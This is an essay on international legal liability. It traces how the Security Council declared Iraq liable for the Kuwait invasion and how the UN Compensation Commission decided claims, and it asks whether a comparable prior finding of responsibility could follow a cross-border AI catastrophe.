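# Settling liability before claims: Security Council findings of responsibility and compensation after an AI catastrophe

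## What has to be decided before anyone is compensated

When a war or disaster harms many people at once, governments sometimes set up a single commission or tribunal, called a mass-claims body, to decide all the resulting compensation claims. One of the best known is the United Nations Compensation Commission (UNCC), which the UN Security Council created in 1991 to decide and pay claims against Iraq for its invasion and occupation of Kuwait. By its own account, the UNCC received about 2.7 million claims and paid $52.4 billion to roughly 1.5 million claimants before it closed in 2022.

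None of those claimants had to prove that Iraq was responsible for the invasion, because the Security Council had already declared Iraq liable in Resolution 687. That declaration was a prior finding of responsibility, meaning a decision, made before anyone examines individual claims, that a named party must answer for a defined class of losses. Such a finding settles some of the questions that somebody has to decide before a victim gets any money.

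### Seven questions

For a claim against a state, the questions come in roughly this order:

1. What happened?
2. Who caused it? This is factual attribution, which means establishing which system, person or organisation caused the event.
3. Does that conduct count as the conduct of a state? This is legal attribution, and the law of state responsibility supplies the test.
4. Did the conduct break a rule that bound the state?
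5. Does the state have a defence?
6. Did the conduct cause this particular claimant's loss?
7. How much is the loss worth? Lawyers call this step quantification.

A tribunal may decide these questions in a different order, but a claimant who loses on any of the first six gets no compensation, even if she has documented her losses well.

Suppose a woman owned an electronics shop in Kuwait City, fled in August 1990, and came home the following spring to bare shelves. The answers to the first five of the seven questions her claim raises are that an army invaded and occupied Kuwait, that the army was Iraq's, that a state's army acts for the state, that the UN Charter forbids one state to use force against the territory of another, and that Iraq had no defence, such as Kuwait's consent. These answers apply equally to a neighbour who lost a car, a migrant worker who lost his wages and an oil company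 that lost its wells. Only the last two questions are about her. One is whether the invasion caused the loss of this stock or she had already sold half of it in July. The other is what the stock was worth, which may be hard to prove because the looters probably took the invoices too.

If 2.7 million claimants each had to establish all seven answers, the process would require 18.9 million determinations. Settling the five common questions once would reduce that to 5.4 million, plus five. These figures are only illustrative, since the questions are not equally hard, but they probably understate the saving. The common questions require military records and arguments about the law of war, and a government will contest them hardest, in a dispute that a shopkeeper is badly placed to win. Settling them once also keeps the results consistent. The UNCC used nineteen panels of commissioners, and if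 each had decided the common questions for itself, two panels could have disagreed about whether the same invasion was lawful.

Ordinary courts struggle with cases on this scale even when nobody disputes the defendant's guilt. *UN Entities' Powers to Establish Administrative Reparations Programs* (2022), an Open Society Foundations briefing paper on the war in Yemen, lists difficulties including the number of individual harms to assess, the cost of litigation to victims, and years of waiting for a judgment that may never come. Administrative programmes can relax the standard of evidence and drop the adversarial procedure. This makes it easier to answer the questions specific to each claim, but somebody still has to answer the questions common to all the claims or find a way round them.

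The line between common and individual questions is not always clear. If local thieves emptied the shop after the police had fled, the question of who caused the loss has to be reopened for that shop, and the outcome depends on how the prior finding defines the losses it covers. If the finding covers only the acts of soldiers, the owner would still have a good deal to prove.

### When a state has to answer

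The Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts (2001) are the standard statement of the rules behind questions 3 to 7. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts that drafts and codifies international law, wrote them. The Articles are not a treaty, but international courts routinely treat much of the text as a statement of customary law, which binds states without their signature.

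Three of the Articles matter most here. Under Article 1, a state is internationally responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits. Under Article 2, an action or omission is internationally wrongful if it is attributable to the state under international law and breaches one of the state's international obligations. Article 31 requires the responsible state to make full reparation for the injury caused by its wrongful act.

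Article 2 therefore covers questions 3 and 4, and the reference to injury "caused" in Article 31 covers question 6. Later Articles cover question 7, compensation for damage that can be assessed in money. The defences in question 5 have their own chapter, which lists six: consent, self-defence, lawful countermeasures, force majeure, distress and necessity. None excuses a breach of the most basic norms of international law, such as the ban on aggression.

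Article 2 does not generally require that the state meant harm or was careless. Whether fault matters depends on the obligation. Some obligations are flat prohibitions, while others require only due diligence, meaning reasonable care that activities under the state's control do not seriously harm other states. A state that took such care has not broken a due diligence obligation, even if the harm occurred.

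Attribution is easy when the state itself acted. Article 4 makes the conduct of any state organ the conduct of the state. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) points out that this holds for an AI system fielded by a state organ, whichever machine carried out the individual act. On that view, autonomy complicates the responsibility of individuals but not that of the state. This seems right, but it answers question 3, not question 2. Someone must first establish that the system caused the damage and that it belonged to the army.

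### When a company has to answer

Private companies build most of the AI systems that people worry about, and a company's conduct does not ordinarily count as the conduct of the state where it has its headquarters. It counts only through particular links, for instance if the state directed or controlled the conduct or later adopted it as its own.

A company normally answers to its victims directly, in a national court and under national law. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) describes an early example, in which seven families sued frontier AI developers in November 2025, claiming that conversations with chatbots had caused psychosis or encouraged suicide. Claimants typically rely on negligence, which requires showing that the company failed to take reasonable care, or on product liability, which requires showing that the product was defective. Legislatures can change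 what a claimant has to prove. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has published a model bill that would add strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness. Victims could sue the frontier developer, including by class action, while businesses that deploy or distribute its models would be exempt. Even if legislatures adopted the bill, victims would still have to show that the developer's system caused their loss.

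Claims against states work differently. International law governs them, and the claimant is usually another state acting for its injured nationals. A country's courts generally have to grant foreign governments immunity for their sovereign acts, and the International Court of Justice can hear a case only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. A victim with a strong case against a government may therefore have nowhere to bring it. This lack of a forum is a large part of what the UNCC changed for people like the Kuwaiti shopkeeper.

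One event can involve both kinds of liability. A developer might owe damages under national law for releasing a dangerous system, while its home state might owe reparation under international law for its own failure to restrain the developer. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) supports such a claim against the state. It argues that the mere possibility of an existential threat from AI already obliges states to act, and that where AI violates the right to life, they must hold those at fault to account and provide redress. If a tribunal accepted that argument, it would answer question 4 even where no treaty mentions AI. But the argument rests on interpretation, and a state that had passed some regulation would reply that it had taken reasonable care.

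### What the Security Council can do

The Security Council is the UN organ with primary responsibility for international peace and security. It has fifteen members under Chapter V of the UN Charter. Five are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Non-procedural decisions need nine votes in favour, including the "concurring votes" of the permanent members (Article 27).

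That phrase is the source of the veto. As the United Nations' *Voting System* page explains, a single negative vote by a permanent member defeats a resolution, while an abstention does not. Resolution 2504 of 2020 passed with one permanent member voting for it and the other four abstaining, according to *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, an article on the website The Procedure of the UN Security Council. A resolution's supporters therefore don't need all five permanent members to vote for it, but they do need none of the five to vote against it.

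Article 27 also requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting, but only on decisions under Chapter VI of the Charter, which deals with peaceful settlement, and on one related kind of decision about regional arrangements. This duty does not apply under Chapter VII, which allows binding measures to maintain or restore peace. A permanent member could therefore vote against a Chapter VII finding of its own responsibility.

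To act under Chapter VII, the Council must first determine under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It then recommends or decides what to do about it. The Council's decisions are binding because UN members agree in Article 25 to accept and carry them out. Article 29 lets the Council create subsidiary organs, and the UNCC was one.

Not everything in a Council resolution is binding. A clearly binding modern resolution contains an Article 39 determination, the words "acting under Chapter VII" and the verb "decides". *Security Council Action Under Chapter VII* (2008), a study by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council, concludes that a decision can bind without naming the chapter. Conversely, a 2007 resolution on Ivory Coast invokes Chapter VII but only "urges" the parties to cooperate, which obliges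 nobody. The study also concludes that Council decisions bind member states, but that their effect on individuals and other non-state actors is uncertain. This complicates compensation after an AI disaster, because an AI developer, unlike Iraq, is usually not a state.

### The prediction about AI

There is no agreed legal definition of an AI catastrophe, but California's Senate Bill 53, a law on transparency in AI development, provides a useful threshold. The law, available in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident in which an advanced model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. For a comparison with Iraq, an AI catastrophe is an event of at least that size whose victims live in several countries. If they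 all lived in one country, its courts and legislature could handle it.

The same law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold meant to cover only the most advanced systems. It does not define "AI agent", but it refers to a model acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The term usually means an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions, such as running code or sending messages, without a person approving each one.

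Suppose the shopkeeper is instead in a city that loses power for a month after a cyberattack, and investigators suspect an AI agent. Her stock is frozen food, and all of it has spoiled. Her last two questions are no harder to answer than they were in Kuwait, and may be easier. The first five are harder, which leads to the prediction that no body would make a finding after an AI catastrophe comparable to the Security Council's finding against Iraq. The prediction rests on three premises.

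First, the cause would be contested, whereas nobody seriously disputed that the army in Kuwait City was Iraq's. In the blackout, the developer might blame the person who gave the agent its instructions, that person might blame the model, and both might blame an old fault in the grid. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, a study of AI harm across borders, Tran (2026) argues that opaque and adaptive systems undermine the assumption of a traceable causal chain on which liability law depends, and that the resulting gaps in evidence work against claimants.

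The second premise is that there would be many contributors. Tran imagines a Southeast Asian firm that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's openly released model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local firm's liability is fairly clear, but the American company's is unsettled. A catastrophe could involve a longer chain, with several developers.

The third premise is that the Council would be unable to act. Open Society Foundations accept that in theory it can set up a reparations programme once it has established a threat to international peace, but add that any permanent member can easily halt one. Many leading AI developers are American or Chinese, and both countries hold a veto. Tran expects rivalry between states to obstruct cooperation on AI, but thinks a sudden and extreme emergency could create a narrow opportunity for it, so this premise can be disputed too.

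Even if all three hold, the prediction does not necessarily follow. The veto can block only the Council. A treaty or a national statute could name a responsible party without a Council vote, as could an agreement signed by that party. Doubts about the cause and the number of contributors would make a finding harder for any body, but a dispute that looks hopeless in the first week may look different after a year of forensic work. A finding comparable to the one against Iraq has to come before the individual claims, but it can come after the investigation.

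## How the Security Council declared Iraq liable

The Security Council developed its finding against Iraq over nine months and five resolutions, changing the wording along the way. The final wording determined which losses the UNCC could compensate and which arguments Iraq could no longer raise.

### From condemnation to a commission

Iraqi troops invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and the Council adopted *Resolution 660 (1990)* the same day. It determined that the invasion was a breach of international peace and security, condemned it, and demanded that Iraq withdraw immediately and unconditionally. It also called on Iraq and Kuwait to start negotiating over their differences. The determination met the requirement of Article 39, but the Council did not mention compensation, and it did not call the invasion unlawful or an "act of aggression", the strongest of the three labels in Article 39.

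The Council addressed compensation nearly three months later, in *Resolution 674 (1990)*, of 29 October. Most of the resolution deals with the foreigners Iraq was holding hostage and the treatment of people in occupied Kuwait. In paragraph 8, which Graefrath (1995) quotes in *Iraqi Reparations and the Security Council*, the Council reminded Iraq that "under international law it is liable for any loss, damage or injury" resulting from the invasion and illegal occupation. In paragraph 9 it invited states to collect information about their own claims and those of their nationals and companies. Iraq still held Kuwait when the Council stated this liability. The Council authorised force only on 29 November, and the coalition's campaign to free Kuwait started on 16 January 1991.

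Resolution 674 did not specify who would decide the claims or where the money would come from. Paragraph 9 referred only to "such arrangements as may be established". Bernhard Graefrath, a former member of the International Law Commission and a severe critic of the compensation scheme, argues that the resolution therefore cannot be the source of the UNCC's authority, though he accepts that it confirmed a duty to make reparation.

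By the end of February the coalition had won and suspended its offensive, and Iraq's foreign minister had written to the UN that his government would comply fully with the Council's resolutions on Kuwait. These included Resolution 674, so his letter already implied that Iraq accepted liability. The Council then demanded explicitly, in *Resolution 686 (1991)* of 2 March, that Iraq "accept in principle its liability under international law" (paragraph 2(b)). The authorisation to use force remained valid until Iraq complied (paragraph 4). Iraq replied the next day that it would comply.

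Graefrath thinks that by accepting liability "in principle", Iraq agreed only to negotiate with the injured states, which would have to settle the amount, the form of payment and the procedure with Iraq. He compares this to the International Court of Justice's 1980 judgment on the American hostages in Tehran. The court held that Iran owed reparation, but it would fix the form and amount only if Iran and the United States failed to agree. On this reading, Iraq had conceded the questions common to all claimants and kept its say on everything else. This is a reasonable reading of the March text, but it is harder to defend as a reading of what followed in April.

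The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)* of 3 April set the terms of the ceasefire. Most of its 34 paragraphs concern the border, Iraq's weapons and the sanctions, but paragraphs 16 to 19 concern money. Paragraph 16 states Iraq's liability, this time without the words "in principle". Paragraph 17 annuls Iraq's repudiation of its foreign debts. Paragraph 18 creates a compensation fund and a commission to run it. Paragraph 19 gives the Secretary-General thirty days to propose how the system would work, including what percentage of its oil exports Iraq would pay into the fund and how the commission would verify claims and resolve disputed ones. Under paragraph 33, a formal ceasefire would take effect once Iraq officially notified the UN that it accepted all of the resolution's provisions.

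Iraq accepted the resolution on 6 April. In a letter of 11 April, the president of the UN Security Council called the acceptance "irrevocable and unqualified". He noted that Iraq's National Assembly had also accepted the resolution, and that the Revolutionary Command Council, the country's highest authority, had made the decision binding in Iraqi law. The formal ceasefire was therefore in effect.

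On 20 May the Council set up the fund and the UNCC in *Resolution 692 (1991)*. It also warned that it intended to keep or reimpose the ban on Iraqi oil exports if Iraq failed to carry out the decisions of the UNCC's Governing Council.

A week later, on 27 May, Iraq protested. In the passages that Graefrath quotes, it complained that Resolution 692 would "endanger not only Iraq but all concepts of justice and equity", and that the Council had made the UNCC both Iraq's adversary and its arbitrator. Graefrath describes this as an objection to the compensation process, which took away Iraq's chance to negotiate its own settlements. He adds that Iraq could not have consented on 6 April to a procedure that did not yet exist. This is a fair objection to the procedure but a weaker one to having a commission at all, since paragraph 18 of the text that Iraq accepted had already announced one.

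### Reading paragraph 16

In paragraph 16, the Council "reaffirms" that Iraq "is liable under international law" for any "direct" loss, damage or injury to foreigners that resulted from its "unlawful invasion and occupation of Kuwait". Nearly every phrase ruled out an argument that someone might otherwise have made before the UNCC.

The Security Council evidently regarded its statement of Iraq's liability in paragraph 16 of Resolution 687 as a decision, because paragraph 19 asks for a programme to implement "the decisions in paragraphs 16, 17 and 18". A critic could still argue from the wording that paragraph 16 decided nothing. It uses "reaffirms", which refers back to earlier statements, above all paragraph 8 of Resolution 674, while paragraphs 17 and 18 use the stronger "decides", the usual mark of a binding decision.

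The Council settled who the wrongdoer was by declaring that "Iraq … is liable". It named the state rather than its president, its army or a particular unit, so a claimant whose car had disappeared did not have to find out which soldiers took it or whether they were acting on orders.

The words "under international law" settled which law applied. This mattered because Iraq had purported to annex Kuwait and could have argued that, under Iraqi law, officials who emptied a Kuwaiti warehouse were requisitioning goods on Iraqi territory. A state cannot use its domestic law to excuse a breach of international law, and the wording ruled out that argument.

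The paragraph does not cover debts that Iraq incurred before 2 August 1990, which remain subject to "the normal mechanisms". If Iraq had failed to pay a foreign contractor for a road finished in 1988, the contractor could not claim the money under the paragraph.

The limit to "direct" loss was new in April 1991. Resolutions 674 and 686 had referred to "any loss". Graefrath assumes that the drafters wanted to keep out claims with only a remote connection to the war. He suggests that they may also have meant to exclude lost profits and compound interest, and to narrow the range of environmental claims, since he sees no reason for the word otherwise. His reading is partly guesswork, because the Council did not define the term and left the UNCC to work out its meaning case by case. In Resolution 692, the Council described all three earlier resolutions as concerning liability for "direct" loss,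 although only the latest of them had used the word in that way.

The paragraph then lists what Iraq is liable for. Earlier texts already covered loss, damage and injury, and this one added "environmental damage and the depletion of natural resources". Iraqi forces had set hundreds of Kuwaiti oil wells on fire, and without the addition Iraq could have argued that polluted air or wasted oil was not the kind of harm for which a state owes money after a war. Graefrath traces the language to General Assembly resolutions on the Palestinian and other Arab territories under Israeli occupation, which had claimed compensation for the depletion of natural resources there. The paragraph also limits claims to "foreign Governments, nationals and corporations", which excludes Iraqi families who lost their homes in the same war.

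Finally, the phrase "unlawful invasion and occupation" identified the wrong. Resolutions 674 and 686 had referred to "the invasion and illegal occupation", so grammatically only the occupation was illegal. Resolution 687 put the adjective first so that it covered both, which removed the ambiguity whether or not the drafters intended it. Calling both unlawful also ruled out any defence, since a state that acts with valid consent or in lawful self-defence has not acted unlawfully. Iraq had claimed in August 1990 that a new government in Kuwait had invited its troops in, but after Resolution 687 it could not put that argument to the UNCC.

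The same phrase tied liability to the invasion itself, so Iraq also had to answer for breaking the rules on when a state may use force (*jus ad bellum*), and not only the rules on how it must fight (*jus in bello*, the laws of war). Kazazi (2018) explains this effect in *United Nations Compensation Commission and Liability for Use of Force*.

Suppose an Iraqi shell aimed at a Kuwaiti barracks destroyed the bakery next door. The shelling may have been lawful, because the laws of war allow attacks on military targets and some damage to their surroundings. If Iraq had been liable only for breaches of those laws, the baker would have had to show where the gunners were aiming and what they knew. Under paragraph 16, he only had to show that the invasion destroyed his bakery and what it was worth. The UNCC's Governing Council later accepted that losses caused by either side's military operations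 could be compensated, so he might have had a claim even if the coalition had fired the shell.

Mojtaba Kazazi, who once headed the UNCC's staff, writes that only the wording of paragraph 16 made this approach possible. That seems right, because a finding limited to war crimes would have identified the wrongdoer but still required proof of the wrong itself in every case.

### Did the Council create the liability or record it?

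Under the general rules of state responsibility, the duty to make reparation arises from the wrongful act itself, without anyone having to declare it. On this view, Iraq owed compensation from the moment it invaded, and the Council only recorded an existing debt. The Council's verbs fit this view, since one can only "remind" a state of something already true. Graefrath thinks most of what the Council did next exceeded its powers, but he agrees that paragraph 16 corresponds to the duty to make reparation under general international law.

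Graefrath lists several earlier occasions on which the Council told a government that it owed compensation or redress after an attack, including Portugal's invasion of Guinea in 1970, South Africa's aggression against Angola in 1976 and its attack on Lesotho in 1982. In 1981 the Council considered Iraq itself "entitled to appropriate redress" after an Israeli attack. The Council did not set up a body to decide claims in any of these cases. It came closest over Guinea, where it asked the Secretary-General to help the government assess the damage. In all of them, the Council seems to have treated the duty to compensate as a consequence of the attack, not as a penalty it had invented.

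Still, paragraph 16 had a legal effect of its own. The UNCC, as the Council's own organ, had to accept the Council's finding that Iraq was liable. If a Kuwaiti company had found another tribunal willing to hear its case, Iraq could have denied liability there, and the tribunal would have had to decide the question itself. The Council also chose to limit its finding to "direct" losses. Paragraph 16 is therefore probably best described as putting Iraq's existing duty to compensate beyond dispute before the UNCC and defining which part of that duty the UNCC could deal with.

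If the Council created Iraq's liability, the debt depends entirely on whether the UN Charter gave the Council power to create it, which is disputed. If the Council only recorded an existing liability, Iraq would still owe compensation even if a court held paragraph 16 to be void. Most of the looting took place before April 1991, so a liability created by Resolution 687 would be retroactive, while one that arose with the invasion would not. If paragraph 16 is the only source of Iraq's liability, nobody can recover losses that were not "direct". If it only limits what the UNCC could pay, a claimant might in theory still pursue those losses in another court that had jurisdiction.

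The Council can record a liability only where the law already imposes one, and the rule against invading a neighbour is among the clearest in international law. The exercise would be harder to repeat after a disaster caused by a private company's AI system, because the company's home state will often be liable only if it failed to exercise due diligence. To declare that state liable, the Council would have to judge how careful it had been, which is much closer to what a court does at the end of a trial.

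### What made the finding possible

According to Kazazi, two factors "arguably" helped the Council agree on Iraq's liability and on Resolution 687 as a whole. The violation was simple and undisputed, and the permanent members were unusually cooperative as the Cold War appeared to be ending.

There is strong evidence that Iraq's responsibility was clear. The Council condemned the invasion within hours, without an investigation, and stated Iraq's liability 88 days later. Hardly anyone believed Iraq's story that a new Kuwaiti government had invited it in. The best evidence comes from states that refused to vote for Resolution 687. Graefrath reports that in the debate, Yemen's representative called it a fact that "responsibility should be borne by Iraq", and Cuba's said it was legitimate for Kuwait to receive full compensation. They objected to how the claims would be decided. Yemen wanted a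 neutral party to decide them, and Cuba argued that the Charter gave this task to the International Court of Justice. The states in the debate also disagreed sharply about how Iraq should pay, but not about whether it owed anything.

The votes also support Kazazi's point about the permanent members, with some qualifications.

| Resolution | Date | In favour | Against | Abstaining or not voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
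| 660 | 2 August 1990 | 14 | 0 | Yemen did not vote |
| 674 | 29 October 1990 | 13 | 0 | Two members abstained |
| 686 | 2 March 1991 | 11 | Cuba | China, India and Yemen abstained |
| 687 | 3 April 1991 | 12 | Cuba | Ecuador and Yemen abstained |
| 692 | 20 May 1991 | 14 | 0 | Cuba abstained |

No permanent member voted against any of the five resolutions. The UN Security Council's voting record for Resolution 660 shows that all five permanent members, including the Soviet Union, supported the original condemnation. All five also voted for Resolution 687, but China abstained on Resolution 686.

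It is less clear how much of this was goodwill. Graefrath quotes a contemporary account that partly attributes the vote authorising force to American side deals with the Soviet Union and China. He also believes that Resolution 687 originated in the US State Department, but he supports this with another scholar's similar impression, not with documents. If bargaining produced some of the votes, the end of the Cold War explains them less completely.

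A declaration of liability also doesn't seem to require an unusually cooperative Council. The resolutions about Portugal, South Africa and Israel date from the Cold War, when the Council's members agreed on little. Each concerned an open military attack, and none of the governments responsible held a veto. Before 1991, however, the Council had never followed such a declaration with a fund, a commission and a claim on the wrongdoer's oil revenue. The cooperation that Kazazi describes probably made these further steps possible.

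Kazazi does not list Iraq's military defeat as a separate factor, but the order of events suggests that it was one. Iraq stayed in Kuwait after the Council told it in October 1990 that it was liable, but in March 1991, after about six weeks of fighting, the same government agreed to the Council's demands in one day. Defeat also left Iraq under an embargo that it could not end by itself. Graefrath points out that after Resolution 687, lifting the embargo required the consent of the permanent members, as imposing it had, so the veto, which usually protects states from the Council, let the United States alone keep the embargo in place.

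The remaining circumstance is the bargain in paragraph 33, under which Iraq had to accept the whole resolution, including its liability, to get the ceasefire. Kazazi describes this acceptance as a condition for ending the allied operations. Graefrath, writing about the similar demand in Resolution 686, says that Iraq had no choice. Lawyers disagree about whether consent under such pressure counts, but the UN relied on it. When the Secretary-General proposed the UNCC's structure in May, he cited both Iraq's acceptance and the Council's resolution as grounds for making Iraq pay. The UNCC therefore began work with a Council finding that Iraq was liable and, on paper, Iraq's own admission.

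Kazazi thinks the circumstances of the Gulf War are unlikely to recur, though he expects the UNCC to remain a precedent that is hard to ignore. He is probably right about the full combination of circumstances, but the Council needed much less to declare Iraq liable. When it first did so, Iraq was undefeated and had agreed to nothing. The Council had only a clear violation and no permanent member willing to veto.

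## What the Compensation Commission still had to decide

The Security Council had settled only the liability questions common to all the claims. The UNCC still had to decide whether the invasion had caused each claimant's loss, although people often describe its job as only putting a figure on the losses.

The Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, set out his design for the UNCC on 2 May 1991 in the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General Pursuant to Paragraph 19 of Security Council Resolution* (1991). In paragraph 20 he described the commission as "not a court or an arbitral tribunal" but a political organ whose work was essentially fact-finding. It would examine claims, value losses and assess payments, and it might act somewhat like a judge only when it resolved disputed claims. The usual summary of the commission's role covers only this part of the report.

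In paragraph 25, however, he said that before claims were checked and valued, somebody had to determine whether each loss was "direct" and resulted from the unlawful invasion and occupation, as paragraph 16 of Resolution 687 required. He recommended that the Governing Council write detailed guidelines on the meaning of direct loss for claimants and the commissioners who would review their claims.

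*Letter dated 10 February 2022 from the President of the Governing Council* (Gaffey, 2022), which contains the UNCC's final report, lists the three tasks of each panel of commissioners. The panel first decided whether a type of loss was a direct result of the invasion and occupation, then whether the claimant had really suffered it, and finally how much it was worth. The second task was necessary because a claimant could describe a loss of the right kind, such as a car stolen by soldiers, without ever having owned a car.

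### How the Governing Council defined "direct"

The Governing Council began to define direct loss in August 1991, in paragraph 18 of Decision 1, which dealt with the most urgent claims of individuals. It repeated the definition in Decision 7, the UN Compensation Commission's *Criteria for additional Categories of Claims* (1992), for individuals with larger claims (paragraph 6), companies (paragraph 21), and governments and international organisations (paragraph 34). For all of them, direct loss included any loss that resulted from:

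- military operations, or the threat of them, "by either side" between 2 August 1990 and 2 March 1991
- people leaving Iraq or Kuwait during that period, being unable to leave, or deciding not to go back
- actions of Iraqi officials, employees or agents, or of bodies that the Iraqi government controlled, in connection with the invasion or occupation
- the breakdown of civil order in either country during the same period
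- hostage-taking or other illegal detention.

With this list, the Governing Council decided for all claims which kinds of connection with the invasion were close enough. The panels then had to decide only whether a given loss had such a connection. Kazazi writes that the list made the commissioners' task even easier than paragraph 16 already had. But in Decision 15, the UN Compensation Commission's *Compensation for Business Losses Resulting from Iraq's Unlawful Invasion* (1993), the Council added that claimants in other situations could also qualify if they produced evidence of a direct loss.

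The words "by either side" made Iraq pay for damage from bombs that it had not dropped, so the baker next to the barracks could claim for a coalition shell that hit his shop. Payne (2016), in *Legal Liability for Environmental Damage*, notes that this rule has been controversial. One can defend it by arguing that there would have been no coalition campaign without the invasion, and that the Security Council had authorised the use of force to end the occupation. The rule did not cover the coalition forces' own costs, as the UN Compensation Commission's Governing Council confirmed in a one-sentence decision, *Military Costs* (1994).

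In Decision 7, the Governing Council excluded compensation for losses resulting from the trade embargo that the Security Council had imposed on Iraq and occupied Kuwait from 6 August 1990. The Governing Council explained in Decision 15 that where the embargo was the only cause of a loss, the link with the invasion was not direct enough.

Causation alone does not seem to justify this difference. Other governments chose to impose the embargo and to bomb, and they did both because Iraq had invaded. The better explanation is probably how widely the losses spread. Bombs and shells did most of their damage in and around the war zone, whereas the embargo affected trade all over the world. Decision 15 mentions a temporary rise in the world oil price, higher costs for refineries that had to find other suppliers, and exporters looking for new markets. If all such losses had counted as direct, Iraq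 would have been liable for an almost unlimited range of them.

Defining "direct" was therefore partly a policy choice about how much of the war's cost Iraq should bear. Three of the governments making that choice, the United States, Britain and France, had fought Iraq. *International Conflict Related Environmental Claims* (De Silva, 2014), a thesis by a lawyer who had worked on the UNCC's environmental claims, concludes that states and the commission's managers influenced its rules as they weighed speedy justice for victims against due process for Iraq. But the coalition could not simply impose its wishes, because the permanent members had no veto in the Governing Council and most decisions needed nine of its fifteen votes. Gaffey reports that the members adopted all 277 decisions by consensus.

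### Four claims

Suppose a Filipino nurse fled Kuwait in September 1990. The item on departures covers her, so she has to show that she was there and left during the period, but not that soldiers threatened her or that she could not have stayed. The same item covers a colleague who was on holiday in Manila when the invasion began and decided not to return.

The Governing Council had fixed the payment for a claim of this kind in advance, at $2,500 for an individual according to Gaffey. The panel had to decide whether the nurse qualified, but did not have to work out what her flight had cost her. The usual summary gets this the wrong way round. If she also wanted money for the furniture she had left behind, she would need a separate claim and more evidence.

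Suppose the woman who came home to an empty electronics shop in Kuwait City had lost stock worth $250,000. The item on Iraqi officials and agents covers her loss if soldiers took the stock, and the item on the breakdown of civil order covers it if local thieves took it after the police had fled. She can recover either way, so she does not need to know who the thieves were. Without the item on civil order, she might have had to persuade a panel that a theft by local people was a direct result of the invasion.

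She still has to prove that the stock was hers, that it was in the shop on 2 August and that it disappeared during the occupation. For a claim this large, Decision 7 requires documents and other evidence of both the circumstances and the amount, and any insurance payout comes off the total. Once she has proved her loss, the UN Compensation Commission has to choose how to value the stock. Its Decision 9, *Propositions and Conclusions on Compensation for Business Losses* (1992), offers several methods for physical assets, including book value (what the owner paid, minus depreciation) and replacement value (the cost of getting an item of the same kind and condition). If half of her televisions were last year's model, these two methods might produce quite different amounts.

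The third claimant is a Danish dairy that sold cheese to a supermarket chain in Kuwait. It lost money in three ways. The chain had signed a contract for October deliveries that never took place. The dairy had also expected the chain to order more for the spring, as it did every year. The dairy's sales to hotels in Cyprus also fell because the crisis kept tourists away.

The dairy could probably recover only for the October contract. Under Decision 9, Iraq is responsible for contract losses that resulted from the invasion, even if Iraq was not a party to the contract. The commissioners might still ask whether the dairy and the chain could have resumed their business after the embargo on Kuwait ended. The claim for the spring orders fails because Iraq is not liable for transactions that a firm merely expected on the basis of past dealings. The claim for the Cypriot sales also fails, because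 under Decision 15 it is not enough to blame the chaotic economic situation that followed the invasion.

The dairy's accountant could calculate all three losses from the same ledgers, but it was harder to decide which of them Iraq had to pay for. The Governing Council allowed claims for lost profits where the claimant could establish them with reasonable certainty, although Graefrath had suspected that the word "direct" might rule them out.

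Decision 9 also dealt with a defence that paragraph 16 had not mentioned. If the dairy's customer had been the Iraqi government, Iraq might have relied on a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when events beyond its control prevent performance. The Governing Council ruled that Iraq could not use such a clause to avoid liability where the invasion had made it impossible for the other party to continue. The Security Council had settled the question of defences for the invasion itself, but some of that question remained to be decided for contracts.

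The fourth claim involves both the embargo and the invasion. Decision 15 gives the example of ships that changed course because Kuwaiti or Iraqi ports were unsafe. Suppose a freighter was carrying rice to Kuwait on 8 August 1990. Iraqi troops held the port, so the captain turned away. The embargo, imposed two days earlier, also prohibited him from delivering the rice. The owner sold the cargo elsewhere and lost $300,000.

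Either the embargo or the occupation of the port would have stopped the delivery without the other. If a cause must make a difference to the outcome, then neither of them caused the loss. The Governing Council avoided this result by treating the two as "parallel causes" and awarding full compensation in principle. The commissioners had to ask whether the invasion would have caused the loss even without the embargo. If so, Iraq owed the whole $300,000, not half.

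By contrast, the owner of a second freighter, carrying rice for Iraq to a safe port in Jordan, would receive nothing if the embargo alone stopped the delivery. If a claim combined embargo losses with losses that qualified for compensation, the commissioners could pay for part of it. They could also reduce an award if the claimant could reasonably have avoided some of the loss, for instance by selling the rice before it spoiled.

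The embargo therefore meant that the commissioners had to do a good deal of work to sort losses by cause. The Governing Council told them to look closely at the alleged cause of every business loss after 6 August 1990. The Council had spared them most of this work for damage from the fighting.

### Who set fire to the oil wells?

The best-known test of the "either side" rule came from the oil-well fires that Iraqi troops left behind. In July 1993 the state-owned Kuwait Oil Company claimed $951.6 million for putting out the burning wells, stopping the flow of oil and gas, and making the wellheads safe. According to the company's account in the UN Compensation Commission's *Executive Summary of the Report and Recommendations Made by the Panel* (1996), Iraqi forces had blown up 798 of 914 working wells, of which 603 were burning and 45 were gushing oil. About 27 firefighting teams from ten countries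 worked on the wells and put out the last fire on 6 November 1991.

Iraq denied responsibility for the fires and blamed allied bombing. It argued that the bombing had broken the chain of causation between the invasion and the fires, so the losses were not direct. It also attacked the company's documents and the credibility of its witnesses, and raised financial objections, but its main argument was about causation. The declaration of liability in paragraph 16 could not settle this argument by itself, because Iraq could accept the declaration in full and still say that somebody else had started the fires.

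The panel's procedure closely resembled a trial. Its three members put written questions to the company, invited Iraq to respond, sent a team to Kuwait to go through the invoices, and then held a hearing. According to the United Nations' *Panel Appointed by Compensation Commission's Governing Council; Concludes Four-Day Review of Claim* (1996), the hearing took place in closed meetings. Iraq's representatives attended as "observers under protest". They stopped attending on the third day, when the panel refused their request for more time to prepare a defence.

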